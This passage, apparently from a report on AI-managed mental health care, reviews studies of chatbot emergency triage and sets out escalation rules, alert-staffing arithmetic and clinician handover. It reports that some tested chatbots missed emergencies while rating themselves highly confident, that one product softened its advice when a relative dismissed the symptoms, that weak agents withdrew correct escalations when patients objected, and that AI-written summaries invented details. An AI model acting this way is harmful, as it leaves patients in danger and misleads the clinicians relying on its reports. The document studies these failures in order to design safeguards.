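Bolpagni and colleagues asked experts which topics a mental health chatbot should monitor. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate a list, see the group's ratings, and rate it again. In October 2024 they recruited 52 people, mostly clinical psychologists, and 39 completed both rounds. A topic stayed on the list if at least 70% of the experts rated it relevant and their ratings were close together. The experts also chose the minimum response to each topic. The results, published in April 2026, cover 14 topics.

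| Minimum response | Topics |
|---|---|
| Give emergency contact details | Suicidal thoughts; suicidal intention and attempts; harassment and abuse |
| Suggest a mental health professional | Psychotic symptoms; violence towards others; self-harm; eating disorders; bullying; depressive symptoms; substance addiction; post-traumatic stress; behavioural addictions |
| Offer self-help techniques | Anxious symptoms |
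| Listen and respond with empathy | Isolation and lack of social support |

The experts agreed strongly about which topics mattered most. The study measured this with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of experts, n is the number of topics, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each topic's total rank and the average total. W is 0 if there is no agreement and 1 if every expert gives the same ranking. Here it was 0.78, which means that the rankings of any two experts had an average correlation of about 0.77. They put suicidal thoughts first, ahead of suicidal intention, because a chatbot that detects the thoughts early leaves more time to help. W does not measure agreement about the responses, which were simply the most popular choices.

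The panel removed manic symptoms from its list because its members doubted that a chatbot could detect them from text. According to the paper's text, the panel removed psychotic symptoms for the same reason, but the paper's final list ranks them third. Nearly all the experts were from Italy, and almost two thirds had five years' experience or less.

The list needs changes before an AI-managed tier could use it. Most patients in the tier already have depressive symptoms, so suggesting a professional whenever a patient mentions them would escalate almost everyone. The service would have to look for new or worsening symptoms instead. The strongest response on the experts' scale was to give the patient emergency contact details. Denise may not call at midnight, but a service with its own clinicians can also alert one of them.

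### How well chatbots recognise an emergency

In 2025, Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 commercial mental health chatbot agents on simulated suicidal risk. According to a 2026 review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, none met the criteria for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis. Responding adequately is harder than recognising danger, because a chatbot can recognise a crisis and still respond badly to it.

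The review also covers an earlier generation of general-purpose models. Researchers put 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three declined to answer the questions experts had rated as very high risk, but did not meaningfully distinguish between intermediate levels of risk.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested newer models in March 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5.4 wrote 112 case descriptions, a psychiatrist checked them, and 50 clinicians rated how urgent each case was. Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote each case as a message from the patient or someone else, typically of more than 500 words, with all the facts needed for a decision. Each chatbot assigned every message one of four urgency levels,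 from routine care to immediate assessment.

The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The 95% confidence interval is 1.8% to 15.9%, which is too wide to conclude that the chatbots are nearly perfect. They missed 8.1% when the researchers used the clinicians' ratings as the standard. Most of their errors (763 of 786) overstated a case's urgency.

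When the chatbots missed an emergency, they often mentioned severe deterioration in their explanations but justified a lower level by saying that the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. They rated their confidence as "high" for all 23 misses, so the ratings would not have helped anyone find them. Newer models were not consistently safer. In four comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same family, sensitivity to emergencies changed by −3.6 to +7.1 percentage points.

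The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in their cutoffs between urgency levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies overstated the urgency of more of the milder cases. The researchers fitted a correction to each chatbot's levels, then applied it to differently worded messages about the same cases. This improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies. A service might be able to reduce false alarms this way, but it would first need to test the correction on new cases.

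ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, appeared to do far worse. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that it recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). They tested it on 60 clinician-written vignettes, which covered 30 scenarios across 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as test results. The researchers ran every vignette in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex.

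The 52% comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health identified an early sign that the patient's breathing was failing, then discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it missed none in 128 responses. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health can misjudge an emergency that depends on how a patient's condition is changing, but not that it misses half of all emergencies.

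Other people's opinions also influenced the chatbot. In borderline cases, its recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when nobody had. If Denise typed that her partner thought she was being dramatic, a chatbot with this weakness might treat her symptoms as less serious.

ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results. The written advice was equally urgent in both versions. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. Normal blood results have no bearing on whether someone is in danger,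 so a service should check that irrelevant details don't switch off its own alerts.

According to the news digest Medical Brief, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. Updates may have fixed some of these faults but could introduce others, so a service would have to repeat its safety tests after each update.

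### Why the results differ

The two 2026 studies used similar four-level scales but found almost opposite patterns. This table shows how often the chatbots chose the correct level.

| Correct level | Weilnhammer and colleagues | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Routine or home care | 46% | 35% |
| See a clinician within a week (Weilnhammer) or within weeks (Ramaswamy) | 20% | 93% |
| Within 24 to 48 hours | 52% | 77% |
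| Emergency | 94% | 48% |

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they tested different types of emergency. Weilnhammer and colleagues used 28 psychiatric emergencies and put all the evidence into one long message. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two medical emergencies in which the danger lay in how the patient's condition was progressing. Results for textbook medical emergencies, which are easier to recognise, were much closer to those for the psychiatric emergencies.

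The systems also differed. Weilnhammer and colleagues queried the underlying models directly, without the instructions and safety software that companies add to consumer products. They note that OpenEvidence, another medical AI product, missed 12.5% of emergencies on the same vignettes given to ChatGPT Health, so the choice of product matters even when the cases are identical. Part of the gap at the second level may come from the wording of the scales, since "within 48 hours" is easier to confuse with "within a week" than with "within weeks". The 29-agent evaluation is even harder to compare with these two because it judged how the agents handled a crisis rather than which urgency level they chose.

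Psychosis and mania are also hard to detect because the patient may not think anything is wrong. Someone in a manic episode might ask for help with a grand business plan, and someone with paranoia might want advice about the neighbours he believes are watching him. Neither request looks like a health question. A patient with an eating disorder might describe dangerous weight loss as progress, and the chatbot can't see her. Weilnhammer and colleagues included all three conditions among their cases, but about a quarter of the messages came from someone other than the patient, such as a worried relative. In an AI-managed tier, the patient is usually the only person typing.

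### Scoring a whole conversation

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which Amazon researchers released in July 2026, scores AI agents on whole conversations. A language model plays the patient. The agent can book appointments, request prescriptions and message the patient's doctor. It sees the patient's medical record but has to ask why the patient is making contact. Ten models each handled 1,200 invented cases, in conversations of up to 15 turns.

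Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and an average of 3 was a pass. Escalation affects two of these dimensions. The triage score depends on whether the agent asked enough questions, considered the symptoms together, and recommended the right level of care, from self-care to emergency services. The safety score drops to 1 if the agent misses emergency symptoms or fails to offer crisis resources in a mental health emergency.

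The overall score can hide such a failure. Safety has a weight of 2.0 out of a total of 8.3, so a conversation that scored 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would get

(2.0 × 1 + 6.3 × 5) / 8.3 = 4.04.

Vatanparvar and colleagues say that the overall score is not a test of whether an agent is safe enough to use. A service choosing an agent should ask for the safety and triage results separately.

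| Model | Passed on triage | Passed on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 94% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 79% |

Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. But when a patient with a complicated history made a routine request, such as changing pharmacy, they often carried it out without asking any clinical questions. The strongest models offered crisis resources when a patient stated suicidal thoughts openly but missed signs that depended on context. Denise's message falls somewhere between an open statement and a sign that depends on context.

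Agents were also worst at triaging terse, stoic and sceptical patients, who may most need careful questions. The weakest agents sometimes withdrew a correct escalation when the patient objected. The most common safety failure was recognising suicidal thoughts but not giving a crisis line number. Vatanparvar and colleagues recommend that the software provide the number automatically, so that this doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Healink uses fixed triggers for the same reason.

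The grading has weaknesses. The two models that served as judges also ranked first and second overall, although they could not see which model had produced each conversation. Clinicians checked 75 conversations and scored within one point of the judges on 84% of them for triage and 79% for safety. But one point on the five-point scale can separate a pass from a fail. The judges were stricter than the clinicians on both dimensions, but a conversation with little to triage gets a 4 by default, which raises the pass rates.

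### From one message to weeks of contact

A vignette gives the chatbot information that a real patient may never provide. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, by the family doctor Lin, describes a British study that measured the difference. When researchers entered complete medical scenarios, three chatbots identified 95% of the conditions. The researchers then randomised 1,298 adults to work through the scenarios with one of the chatbots or with a source of their choice, usually a search engine. Chatbot users reached the right diagnosis only 34% of the time, and did no better overall than people using a search engine. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses what appears to be the same study and attributes the poor results both to people leaving out details or misreading the answers and to models focusing on a single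 term or responding inconsistently to similar symptoms.

Those people were acting out a scenario and, unlike Ruth, had no reason to hide anything. Over several weeks, a patient may also learn which phrases trigger the crisis message and stop using them.

Evidence of danger may also be spread over many conversations. Denise might write in week two that she has stopped seeing friends, in week four that she is giving up her evening class, and in week five that her family would be better off without her. A vignette would put these facts in one paragraph, but in a real service the software must store the earlier remarks and retrieve them at the right moment. If it reads only the current session, it has just the last remark to go on, which is ambiguous by itself.

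MindEval, a longer test from 2025 that Vatanparvar and colleagues mention, uses simulated therapy conversations of 20 to 40 turns. Every frontier model scored below 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Those scores measure the quality of the therapy, and a model with a low score might still recognise an emergency.

In 2023, *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* tested when 25 chatbot agents would refer a user to human help as the user's messages became more severe. On average, the agents first recommended human help at a point equivalent to a PHQ-9 score of 12, and insisted on it only at 27, the highest possible score. Those models are long out of date, but an AI-managed tier needs the same kind of test, run over weeks. Simulated patients could deteriorate gradually across separate sessions, and some could deny suicidal thoughts when the chatbot asks. The main results would be the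 share of endangered patients the system flagged and the time between the first warning sign and the alert.

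## The rules that decide when to escalate

Before the system flags Denise's message, the service needs to have decided who must receive the alert and how quickly, because there will be no chance to work this out at midnight. It also needs a plan for alerts that nobody answers.

### A rule for each kind of trigger

The example rules below would suit a service like Denise's. A real service would have to agree the time limits with its clinicians and test them.

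| Trigger | Urgency | Whom the system contacts | Time limit | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute danger in a message, call or questionnaire answer | Emergency | Duty clinician, by telephone; the patient sees a crisis number immediately | Clinician contacts the patient within 15 minutes | After 5 minutes the call goes to a second clinician, then to the crisis team or emergency services |
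| Reliable worsening: PHQ-9 up by 6 or more, or GAD-7 by 4 or more, since the start | Urgent | The patient's named clinician | Call to the patient within 1 working day | Duty clinician makes the call the next morning |
| No improvement: still a clinical case after six weeks, with no reliable fall in score | Planned | Named clinician and supervisor | Decision on stepping up within 5 working days | The service books a place at the higher step, which a clinician can cancel |
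| Missed contacts: two weekly questionnaires in a row | Prompt | Staff member who telephones patients | 2 working days, or the same day after an earlier danger alert | Named clinician tries another agreed route; the case stays open |
| Patient asks for a human | Prompt | Named clinician | 1 working day | Duty clinician calls |
| AI's own uncertainty: its checks disagree about danger | Urgent | Duty clinician | Reads the conversation within 1 hour | Becomes an acute danger alert |
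| Technical failure: the chatbot, alerts or incoming data stop | Emergency | On-call engineer and duty clinician | 30 minutes | The service suspends the chatbot, gives patients a number to ring, and telephones everyone with an open alert |

When several rules apply at once, the most urgent should win, and a good questionnaire score should never cancel a danger alert.

The emergency row ends with a crisis team because NHS England wants more specialised services than talking therapy to help anyone who has clear plans for suicide or intends to act on suicidal thoughts. It does not exclude people from talking therapy for having suicidal thoughts alone.

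The score changes for reliable worsening come from NHS England, which also asks services to hold scheduled reviews. It says that patients who are still clinical cases after low-intensity treatment should get at least one full course of high-intensity treatment in the same episode of care. The six-week deadline is my choice, and it falls within a normal low-intensity course of five to eight sessions. Research has not established a single cut-off either. *The Efficacy and Cost-Effectiveness of Stepped Care Prevention and Treatment* covers eight trials with widely differing criteria. In some, patients moved up if their score was still above a fixed level, and in one, they moved up if it had improved by less than 5 points.

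Missed contacts are common, so the rule has to be selective. The Strategy Unit's *Interventions to increase engagement with and adherence to NHS Talking Therapies* (2026) reports that patients at one service fail to attend about 12% of appointments. If 12% of 8,000 patients missed a questionnaire each week, staff would have 960 people to chase. About 115 would miss two in a row if the misses were independent, and more if the same people kept missing them. Interviewees gave reasons other than deterioration, including lack of time, low motivation and feeling forgotten between assessment and treatment. A telephone call may help patients who feel forgotten, even if they are no worse.

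Patients should not have to justify asking for a human, since NHS England wants patients' choices to guide their treatment. Such a request may also be a weak warning sign. In *Stepping Up*, an analysis of 151 people having internet CBT, those who would have preferred another treatment were somewhat more likely to meet the criteria for escalation (p = 0.048).

The uncertainty rule should depend on disagreement between separate checks, not on how confident the AI claims to be. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested were just as confident when they missed an emergency. Denise's message might reach a clinician under this rule if the classifier flagged it but the keyword list found nothing.

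*Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed protocol for handling errors by AI-HEALS, a chatbot for people in Beijing who have had a narrowed heart artery reopened. A single critical error, such as telling a patient to stop a heart medicine or failing to urge immediate care for chest pain, suspends the question-answering function. So do three poor answers to the same type of question within a week, or an error rate above 5% in spot checks. The function resumes only after experts have confirmed the correction. An AI-managed tier would need the same rule, and enough staff to look after patients during a suspension.

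### How three systems escalate

AI-HEALS has much weaker escalation rules. It cannot raise an alert in real time or pass a conversation to a clinician automatically. Instead, the research team tells patients that if they have symptoms such as chest pain or fainting, or thoughts of suicide, they should not rely on the chatbot but should contact their doctor, go to the nearest emergency department or ring the emergency number.

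Researchers read the conversation logs daily and refer patients to the clinical team when necessary. A patient who mentions chest pain an hour after that day's review could wait 23 hours for anyone to notice. If a patient stops entering data, the software takes no action, although a researcher may get in touch.

Li and colleagues present AI-HEALS as a health education tool added to routine care. These rules may be adequate for that purpose, but not for Denise, because they leave her to decide when to escalate and she may be too depressed to ask for help. Li and colleagues' trial enrolled 86 people and was due to finish in August 2026.

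*A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance*, from the American healthcare company Included Health, describes an assistant that does escalate. The company built it on GPT-4 and offered it to half its patients from June to August 2025. A classifier trained on 200 earlier conversations sorts each query as standard, high-risk or emergency. After its introduction, 65% fewer standard-risk queries went straight to the human support team.

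That is the company's own figure, and it measures saved work rather than safety. The classifier handled 80% of queries appropriately, but the summary does not include how many of the rest the classifier rated too low. The guardrail failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases, though the company says the assistant still directed those patients to appropriate care. Included Health could count these failures because clinicians read every clinical conversation daily for seven weeks.

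The chemotherapy follow-up system at a hospital in Qingdao, China, uses fixed rules, not a language model, to decide when to escalate. Jing, Ye and Liu (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI-assisted digital health follow-up system integrating humanistic care*, compared 96 patients who used it with 93 who had conventional care. Patients reported their symptoms, and the rules raised an alert when the severity, duration or combination of symptoms met preset criteria. A DeepSeek language model processed free text and drafted explanations. Nurses reviewed the alerts and could change or withhold what the model had written.

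Over three months the system raised 214 alerts. Nurses judged that 187 of them (87%) needed follow-up, and acted on 168:

| Nurse's action | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Telephone call | 96 |
| Extra guidance | 51 |
| Advice to attend a clinic | 14 |
| Referral to a doctor | 7 |

The 87% is far higher than most positive predictive values in this field, partly because "needs follow-up" is an easy standard to meet. Only 21 alerts (10%) led to a clinic recommendation or a referral to a doctor. Nurses also judged the alerts against preset symptom criteria, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the rules were right.

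Jing and colleagues report that nurses responded within 24 hours to 94 of 96 "inquiries or alerts" (98%), but the system logged 214 alerts and 372 inquiries. Nurses reviewed alerts during scheduled working periods, so the system was not designed for emergencies at night. The researchers did not measure how many deteriorating patients the rules missed. Patients who used the system reported a better quality of life, but they were not randomised, and preference partly determined who got the system.

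### How likely danger has to be

All these systems need a threshold for raising an alert, and the right one depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that Denise is in danger. If a clinician reviews her case and she is safe, the service has lost C_false, the cost of an unnecessary review. If nobody reviews it and she is in danger, the loss is C_miss. Escalating therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not escalating has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Escalation is the better choice when

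p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a deterioration is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the AI should escalate when the probability of deterioration is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. The clinician should therefore review Denise's case even if there is a 99% chance that she is safe.

The ratio of 200 is a value judgement, and the result is sensitive to it. If a miss were judged 2,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the threshold would be 0.05%. In a tier where 0.1% of patients become acutely unwell each week, clinicians would then have to review everyone every week.

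The formula also assumes that a review always prevents the harm. If a review works only half the time, escalating has half the benefit and the threshold rises to about 1%. The formula also needs p to be a real probability, checked against what happened to past patients. If 2% of the patients whom the software scores at 0.3% turn out to be in danger, the service will fail to escalate people whose risk is above the threshold.

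### How many clinicians the alerts need

Suppose a service has 8,000 patients in its low-risk tier and 8 of them become acutely unwell in a given week. A detection system with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 7.2 of the 8 on average, along with 2% of the other 7,992 patients, which is about 160 false alarms. Only 4.3% of the roughly 167 alerts are true, and reviewing them all at 20 minutes each takes about 56 hours.

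A service that staffed exactly 56 hours would soon have a long backlog, because alerts arrive unevenly. Hours when the reviewer has nothing to do can't make up for hours when five alerts arrive together. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, which gives a mean wait of

ρ / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of alerts arriving per staffed hour, μ is the number a reviewer can handle in an hour (here 3), and ρ = λ/μ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 60 staffed hours, λ is 2.78 and ρ is 0.93, so the mean wait is 0.93 / 0.22, or about 4.3 hours.

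| Staffed hours per week | Reviewer busy | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 93% | 4.3 hours | 75% |
| 75 | 74% | 1 hour | 34% |
| 168 (all day, every day) | 33% | 10 minutes | 4% |

Increasing staffing by 25%, from 60 to 75 hours, cuts the mean wait by more than three quarters. The reviewer's spare time, a quarter of the shift, keeps the queue short, so a manager who cuts the hours because the reviewer seems idle would lengthen the wait.

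The model assumes one reviewer at a time, who takes alerts in order of arrival. Alerts arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 20 minutes, so many are short and a few are long. The model also assumes that alerts arrive only while someone is on duty, which is the least realistic assumption for a chatbot that people use at night. With 60 staffed hours a week, nobody is on duty for the other 108. If alerts arrived evenly through the week, nearly two thirds would come during those hours and wait for the next shift, so delays would be much longer than the table shows.

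Even the one-hour average is too slow for someone in immediate danger, so urgent alerts need priority. Suppose 20 of the 167 alerts are emergencies and the service has 60 staffed hours. If emergencies go to the front of the queue, their mean wait falls from 4.3 hours to 21 minutes, and everyone else's rises to 4.8 hours. Most of those 21 minutes are spent waiting for the reviewer to finish the current case. If an emergency can interrupt that case, the mean wait drops to about 2.5 minutes. To meet the 15-minute limit in the rule table, the service therefore needs to let emergencies interrupt other cases as well as go first in the queue, and to have someone on duty at all hours.

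How the system grades alerts matters more when clinicians answer urgent ones first. If it grades Denise's message as routine, she waits longer than she would in a single queue.

The detection system also misses an average of 0.8 of the 8 unwell patients each week, or about 42 people a year. If clinicians checked a random sample of 200 unflagged patients every week, they would find only about one of these missed cases a year. A service will learn more by reviewing the earlier conversations of every patient who later had a serious event.

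### Tired reviewers and moved thresholds

The reviewer in this example sees about 22 false alarms for every true one. People in this position tend to respond more slowly, skim the alerts or dismiss them out of habit, which is known as alarm fatigue. If it led reviewers to dismiss one true alert in five, the combined sensitivity of the software and reviewers would fall from 90% to 72%, even though the software would test as well as before. Even in Qingdao, where nurses thought most alerts were worth following up, Jing and colleagues list the extra work of reviewing them among the main difficulties. They did not measure whether the nurses' attention declined.

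A service could add a few invented cases to the alert queue to check whether its reviewers still catch them. It could also combine alerts about the same patient into one, and rotate the work so that nobody reviews alerts all day.

A service with too few reviewers can also raise the alert threshold until its staff can handle the alerts. Suppose a stricter threshold gives 70% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity. Weekly alerts fall from 167 to about 70, and reviewing them takes 23 hours instead of 56. But the system now misses 2.4 unwell patients a week instead of 0.8. The service avoids 96 unnecessary reviews but has 1.6 more misses, or 60 reviews avoided for each extra miss. The stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 60 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and the service had judged it 200 times as bad.

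After staff complain about the number of alerts, an engineer may change a setting so that the system misses more deteriorating patients, without anyone openly deciding to accept that. The service should therefore treat a change of threshold as a clinical decision, with a named person responsible and an estimate of how many more patients will be missed. If it doesn't have enough staff to handle the alerts at its chosen threshold, it should put fewer patients in the tier. NHS England already expects services to give staff enough time within their contracted hours to deal with unpredictable risks.

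### Patients who stay too long at the lower step

Staff shortages affected who moved up in stepped care long before AI. Richards, Bower and colleagues (2012), in *Delivering stepped care*, followed 7,698 patients referred to four NHS services. At every service, fewer than 10% stepped up from low- to high-intensity treatment, although the share who went straight to high-intensity treatment ranged from 3% to 45%. The researchers warned that services without enough high-intensity therapists might inappropriately "hold" patients at the lower step.

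One of the four had so few therapists available that it gave 22 low-intensity treatments for every high-intensity one. This was partly because its experienced clinicians were busy assessing patients and had little time to treat them. An AI-managed tier could have the same problem if its therapists also review the alerts, since 56 hours of review a week would fill about one and a half full-time posts.

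These figures don't prove that patients were stuck on a failing treatment. The services could not supply outcome data, so Richards and colleagues could not tell how many of those who stayed had recovered. About 30% also dropped out. But without outcome data, the services lacked the systematic monitoring that is supposed to make stepped care correct itself.

More recent figures are higher. Data from 2022 to 2024, which Thew and colleagues used to find their comparison patients, suggest that about 31% of people who started with individual low-intensity treatment later had at least one high-intensity session (2,934 of 9,540, excluding some diagnoses). The internet CBT programme in *Stepping Up* had explicit criteria for moving up, and a fifth of patients met them within 20 weeks.

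The share of patients who escalate also depends on how big each step is. In *Incorporating a Stepped Care Approach Into Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, a small Canadian trial, 20 of the 28 patients who started stepped treatment moved up. For 15 of them, the highest step was a telephone call, and only two saw a psychiatrist. An AI-managed tier could also use small steps. Owen might get a weekly call from a practitioner as soon as his progress stalled, instead of waiting until he qualified for a full course of therapy.

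It is less clear whether stepping up more patients leads to more recovery. *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)* compared local NHS areas in 2015–16. Recovery rates were highest in areas where a large share of patients had both low- and high-intensity treatment, and low where many had only low-intensity treatment. But areas with more therapists may have been better run or had fewer social problems. *Impact of a progressive stepped care approach*, an observational study of one service, suggests that even people with severe scores may do better where most patients receive only low-intensity treatment.

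A low step-up rate could mean that the first treatment works well or that the service is ignoring patients who don't improve. A more useful measure is how many of the patients who met the step-up rule moved up, and how long they waited. The rule table makes the booking automatic after six weeks without improvement because patients otherwise stay at the same step if nobody makes a decision.

### Stepping back down

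Step-down frees therapists for people who need them more. If Denise recovers with a therapist, she might move back to the chatbot for a while before leaving the service. NHS England says patients should step down when a less intensive treatment becomes more appropriate, but sets no threshold score.

The threshold for stepping down should be well below the threshold for stepping up, because scores are noisy. Given the reliability and spread of PHQ-9 scores reported earlier, a single score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If patients moved up at 15 or above and down at 14 or below, someone whose true level was close to the boundary would score on either side about half the time, and could change tiers every other week. If stepping down required a score of 9 or lower, a patient with a true level of 15 would score that low by chance only about 1% of the time, and hardly ever twice in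 a row.

Each move also has a cost, from the change of therapist and any extra wait. Call this cost K. Let p now be the probability that the patient needs the higher tier, C_false the cost of treating someone there unnecessarily, and C_miss the cost of leaving someone in the lower tier who needs more. Adding K to the earlier comparison gives two thresholds:

step up when p > (C_false + K) / (C_false + C_miss)

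step down when p < (C_false − K) / (C_false + C_miss).

If C_false is 10, C_miss is 30 and K is 5, the service should move a patient up when p exceeds 37.5%, move them down when p falls below 12.5%, and otherwise leave them where they are. Without K, the penalty for moving a patient, both thresholds would be 25%. The rule with K applies only to changes of treatment. A clinician should respond to acute danger immediately, whatever the penalty for a later change of tier.

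A reasonable rule for stepping Denise down might require a PHQ-9 score below 10 on three questionnaires in a row and no danger alert for a month. It should also cover how she is managing at work and at home, because NHS England warns that disability does not always decrease as symptoms improve. Her score could fall while her partner still controlled her money, so a clinician should make the decision with her. Staff shortages should not make it easier to step her down or harder to trigger an alert.

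The service can make stepping down safer by letting her return to the same therapist without a new assessment or another wait. This would reduce K and bring the two thresholds closer together, so she could step down sooner and step up again at the first clear sign of relapse.

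## How a patient is handed over to a clinician

At ten past midnight the software flags Denise's message. She answers the software's question about suicidal thoughts by saying that she sometimes has them, but not tonight. The service's rules give a clinician 15 minutes to reach her. Whether a clinician meets that deadline depends on practical arrangements, such as who picks up the alert and what information they can see.

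### From the alert to the call

The software telephones the duty clinician, Priya (also invented), because an email can sit unread. The log should record delivery, acknowledgement and acceptance separately. Delivery means only that Priya's phone received the alert. She acknowledges it by opening it, and accepts it by recording that she will deal with Denise herself. If the log records an opened alert as accepted, two clinicians can open the same alert and each assume the other is ringing Denise.

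| Time | What happens | Who is responsible for Denise |
|---|---|---|
| 00:10 | Software alerts Priya and shows Denise a crisis number | Priya, as duty clinician |
| 00:12 | Priya opens the alert and accepts it | Priya |
| 00:16 | Priya reaches Denise by telephone | Priya |
| 00:50 | They have agreed a plan for the night, and Priya records it | Priya |
| 09:20 | Denise's named clinician accepts the case and rings her | The named clinician |

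Software cannot hold responsibility, so the rota has to state who is responsible until someone accepts the alert. Here, Priya is responsible from the moment the alert goes out. If she doesn't answer within five minutes, the alert and the responsibility both pass to a second clinician. At the morning handover, Priya stays responsible until the named clinician accepts, so leaving a note is not enough.

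The software should tell Denise at once that it has alerted a clinician, when to expect a call and from what number, and which crisis line she can ring now. It should also ask where she is and whether it is safe to ring her, since someone else may be in the room. It should not say that a clinician will call until one has accepted the handover.

The AI should also tell the patient what information it is passing on. In *Conversational AI for perinatal mental health*, Yang and Lin (2026) set out a stepped-care framework for chatbots that support people during pregnancy and after birth. They point out that many new parents hide their distress from professionals because they fear judgement or the involvement of child protection services. These parents may confide in a chatbot because it seems separate from that system, and an unexplained call from a clinician could discourage them from doing so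 again.

While Denise waits, the chatbot should stop the therapy exercise. Yang and Lin want the system to bypass generative AI in a crisis and follow fixed rules, as a postpartum version of the chatbot Woebot did when it detected certain keywords. Fixed replies are easy to check, but they can feel cold to someone in crisis. To make them warmer, the software could draw on Denise's safety plan, where she has already written down what helps. If she keeps typing, the software should forward each message to Priya and reassess the urgency.

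### Live transfer, call-back or emergency services

| Route | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Live transfer: a clinician joins while the patient is still in the conversation | The patient is distressed but responding | Nobody is free, or the patient leaves while waiting |
| Call-back | The patient can safely wait for the agreed time | She ignores an unknown number or can't talk privately |
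| Emergency services | The danger is immediate, or a patient at risk can't be reached | The crew has no address, or the visit frightens her into hiding her thoughts next time |

A live transfer would suit Denise best because she might close the app if she had to wait. The chatbot should stay in the conversation until Priya has spoken to her.

A call-back needs a rule for unanswered calls. Priya might ring twice, send a text, try the emergency contact Denise gave, and then ask the crisis team or emergency services to check on her. If the danger is immediate, Priya should ring 999 herself, give Denise's location, and stay responsible until the crew confirms it is with Denise. Telling a suicidal patient to ring 999 is useful advice but not a handover, because nobody has accepted responsibility for her. These recommendations come from reasoning about how each route can fail, not from trials comparing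 the routes.

### What the record should contain

Many hospitals use a format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), which puts the reason for the call first. Denise's record might look like this, with a fifth row for what is unknown, because SBAR has no fixed place for it.

| Part | Denise's record |
|---|---|
| Situation | Her exact words about her family, with the time; her reply that she sometimes thinks of suicide, but not tonight; her telephone number, her location, and whether it is safe to ring |
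| Background | Depression as the main problem; PHQ-9 scores of 14, 11 and 20, with her answers to the ninth question; her safety plan; any earlier danger alerts |
| Assessment | Which automatic checks fired and which did not; the software's urgency rating, labelled as the software's |
| Recommendation | Clinician to ring within 15 minutes; what the chatbot has already advised, including the crisis number |
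| Unknown | Whether she has a plan or the means to carry it out; whether she is alone; who else can read her phone |

The patient's own words matter because a paraphrase can change the meaning. A new mother may have a horrifying, unwanted thought about her baby coming to harm. If the record says "thoughts of harming infant", a clinician may take it for intent. Yang and Lin also warn that some patients describe depression as pain or heaviness, which software may read as ordinary tiredness. If the summary translates "my heart feels heavy" into "reports fatigue", the clinician won't see the sign of depression either.

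Yang and Lin want every escalation to leave a timestamped record of the trigger, the AI's recommendation, what the clinician did and how the case ended. The service can then measure separately how long clinicians take to accept a case and how long they take to reach the patient. If they accept quickly but reach the patient slowly, the service probably has the wrong telephone numbers rather than too few staff.

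The best evidence for structured handover comes from a different format, I-PASS. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared nine children's hospitals before and after doctors adopted it. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harms by 30%. The programme also included training, observation and feedback, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the format. The study also covered only handovers between doctors. We can reasonably expect some benefit when software sends the information, but it may not be as large.

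### Errors in AI-written summaries

A language model could write the whole record, but it may invent details or leave out important ones. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025) reports a study in which clinicians checked AI-written consultation notes sentence by sentence. The model had invented 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences, and 44% of these inventions were serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. It had also left out 3.45% of what was said in the consultations.

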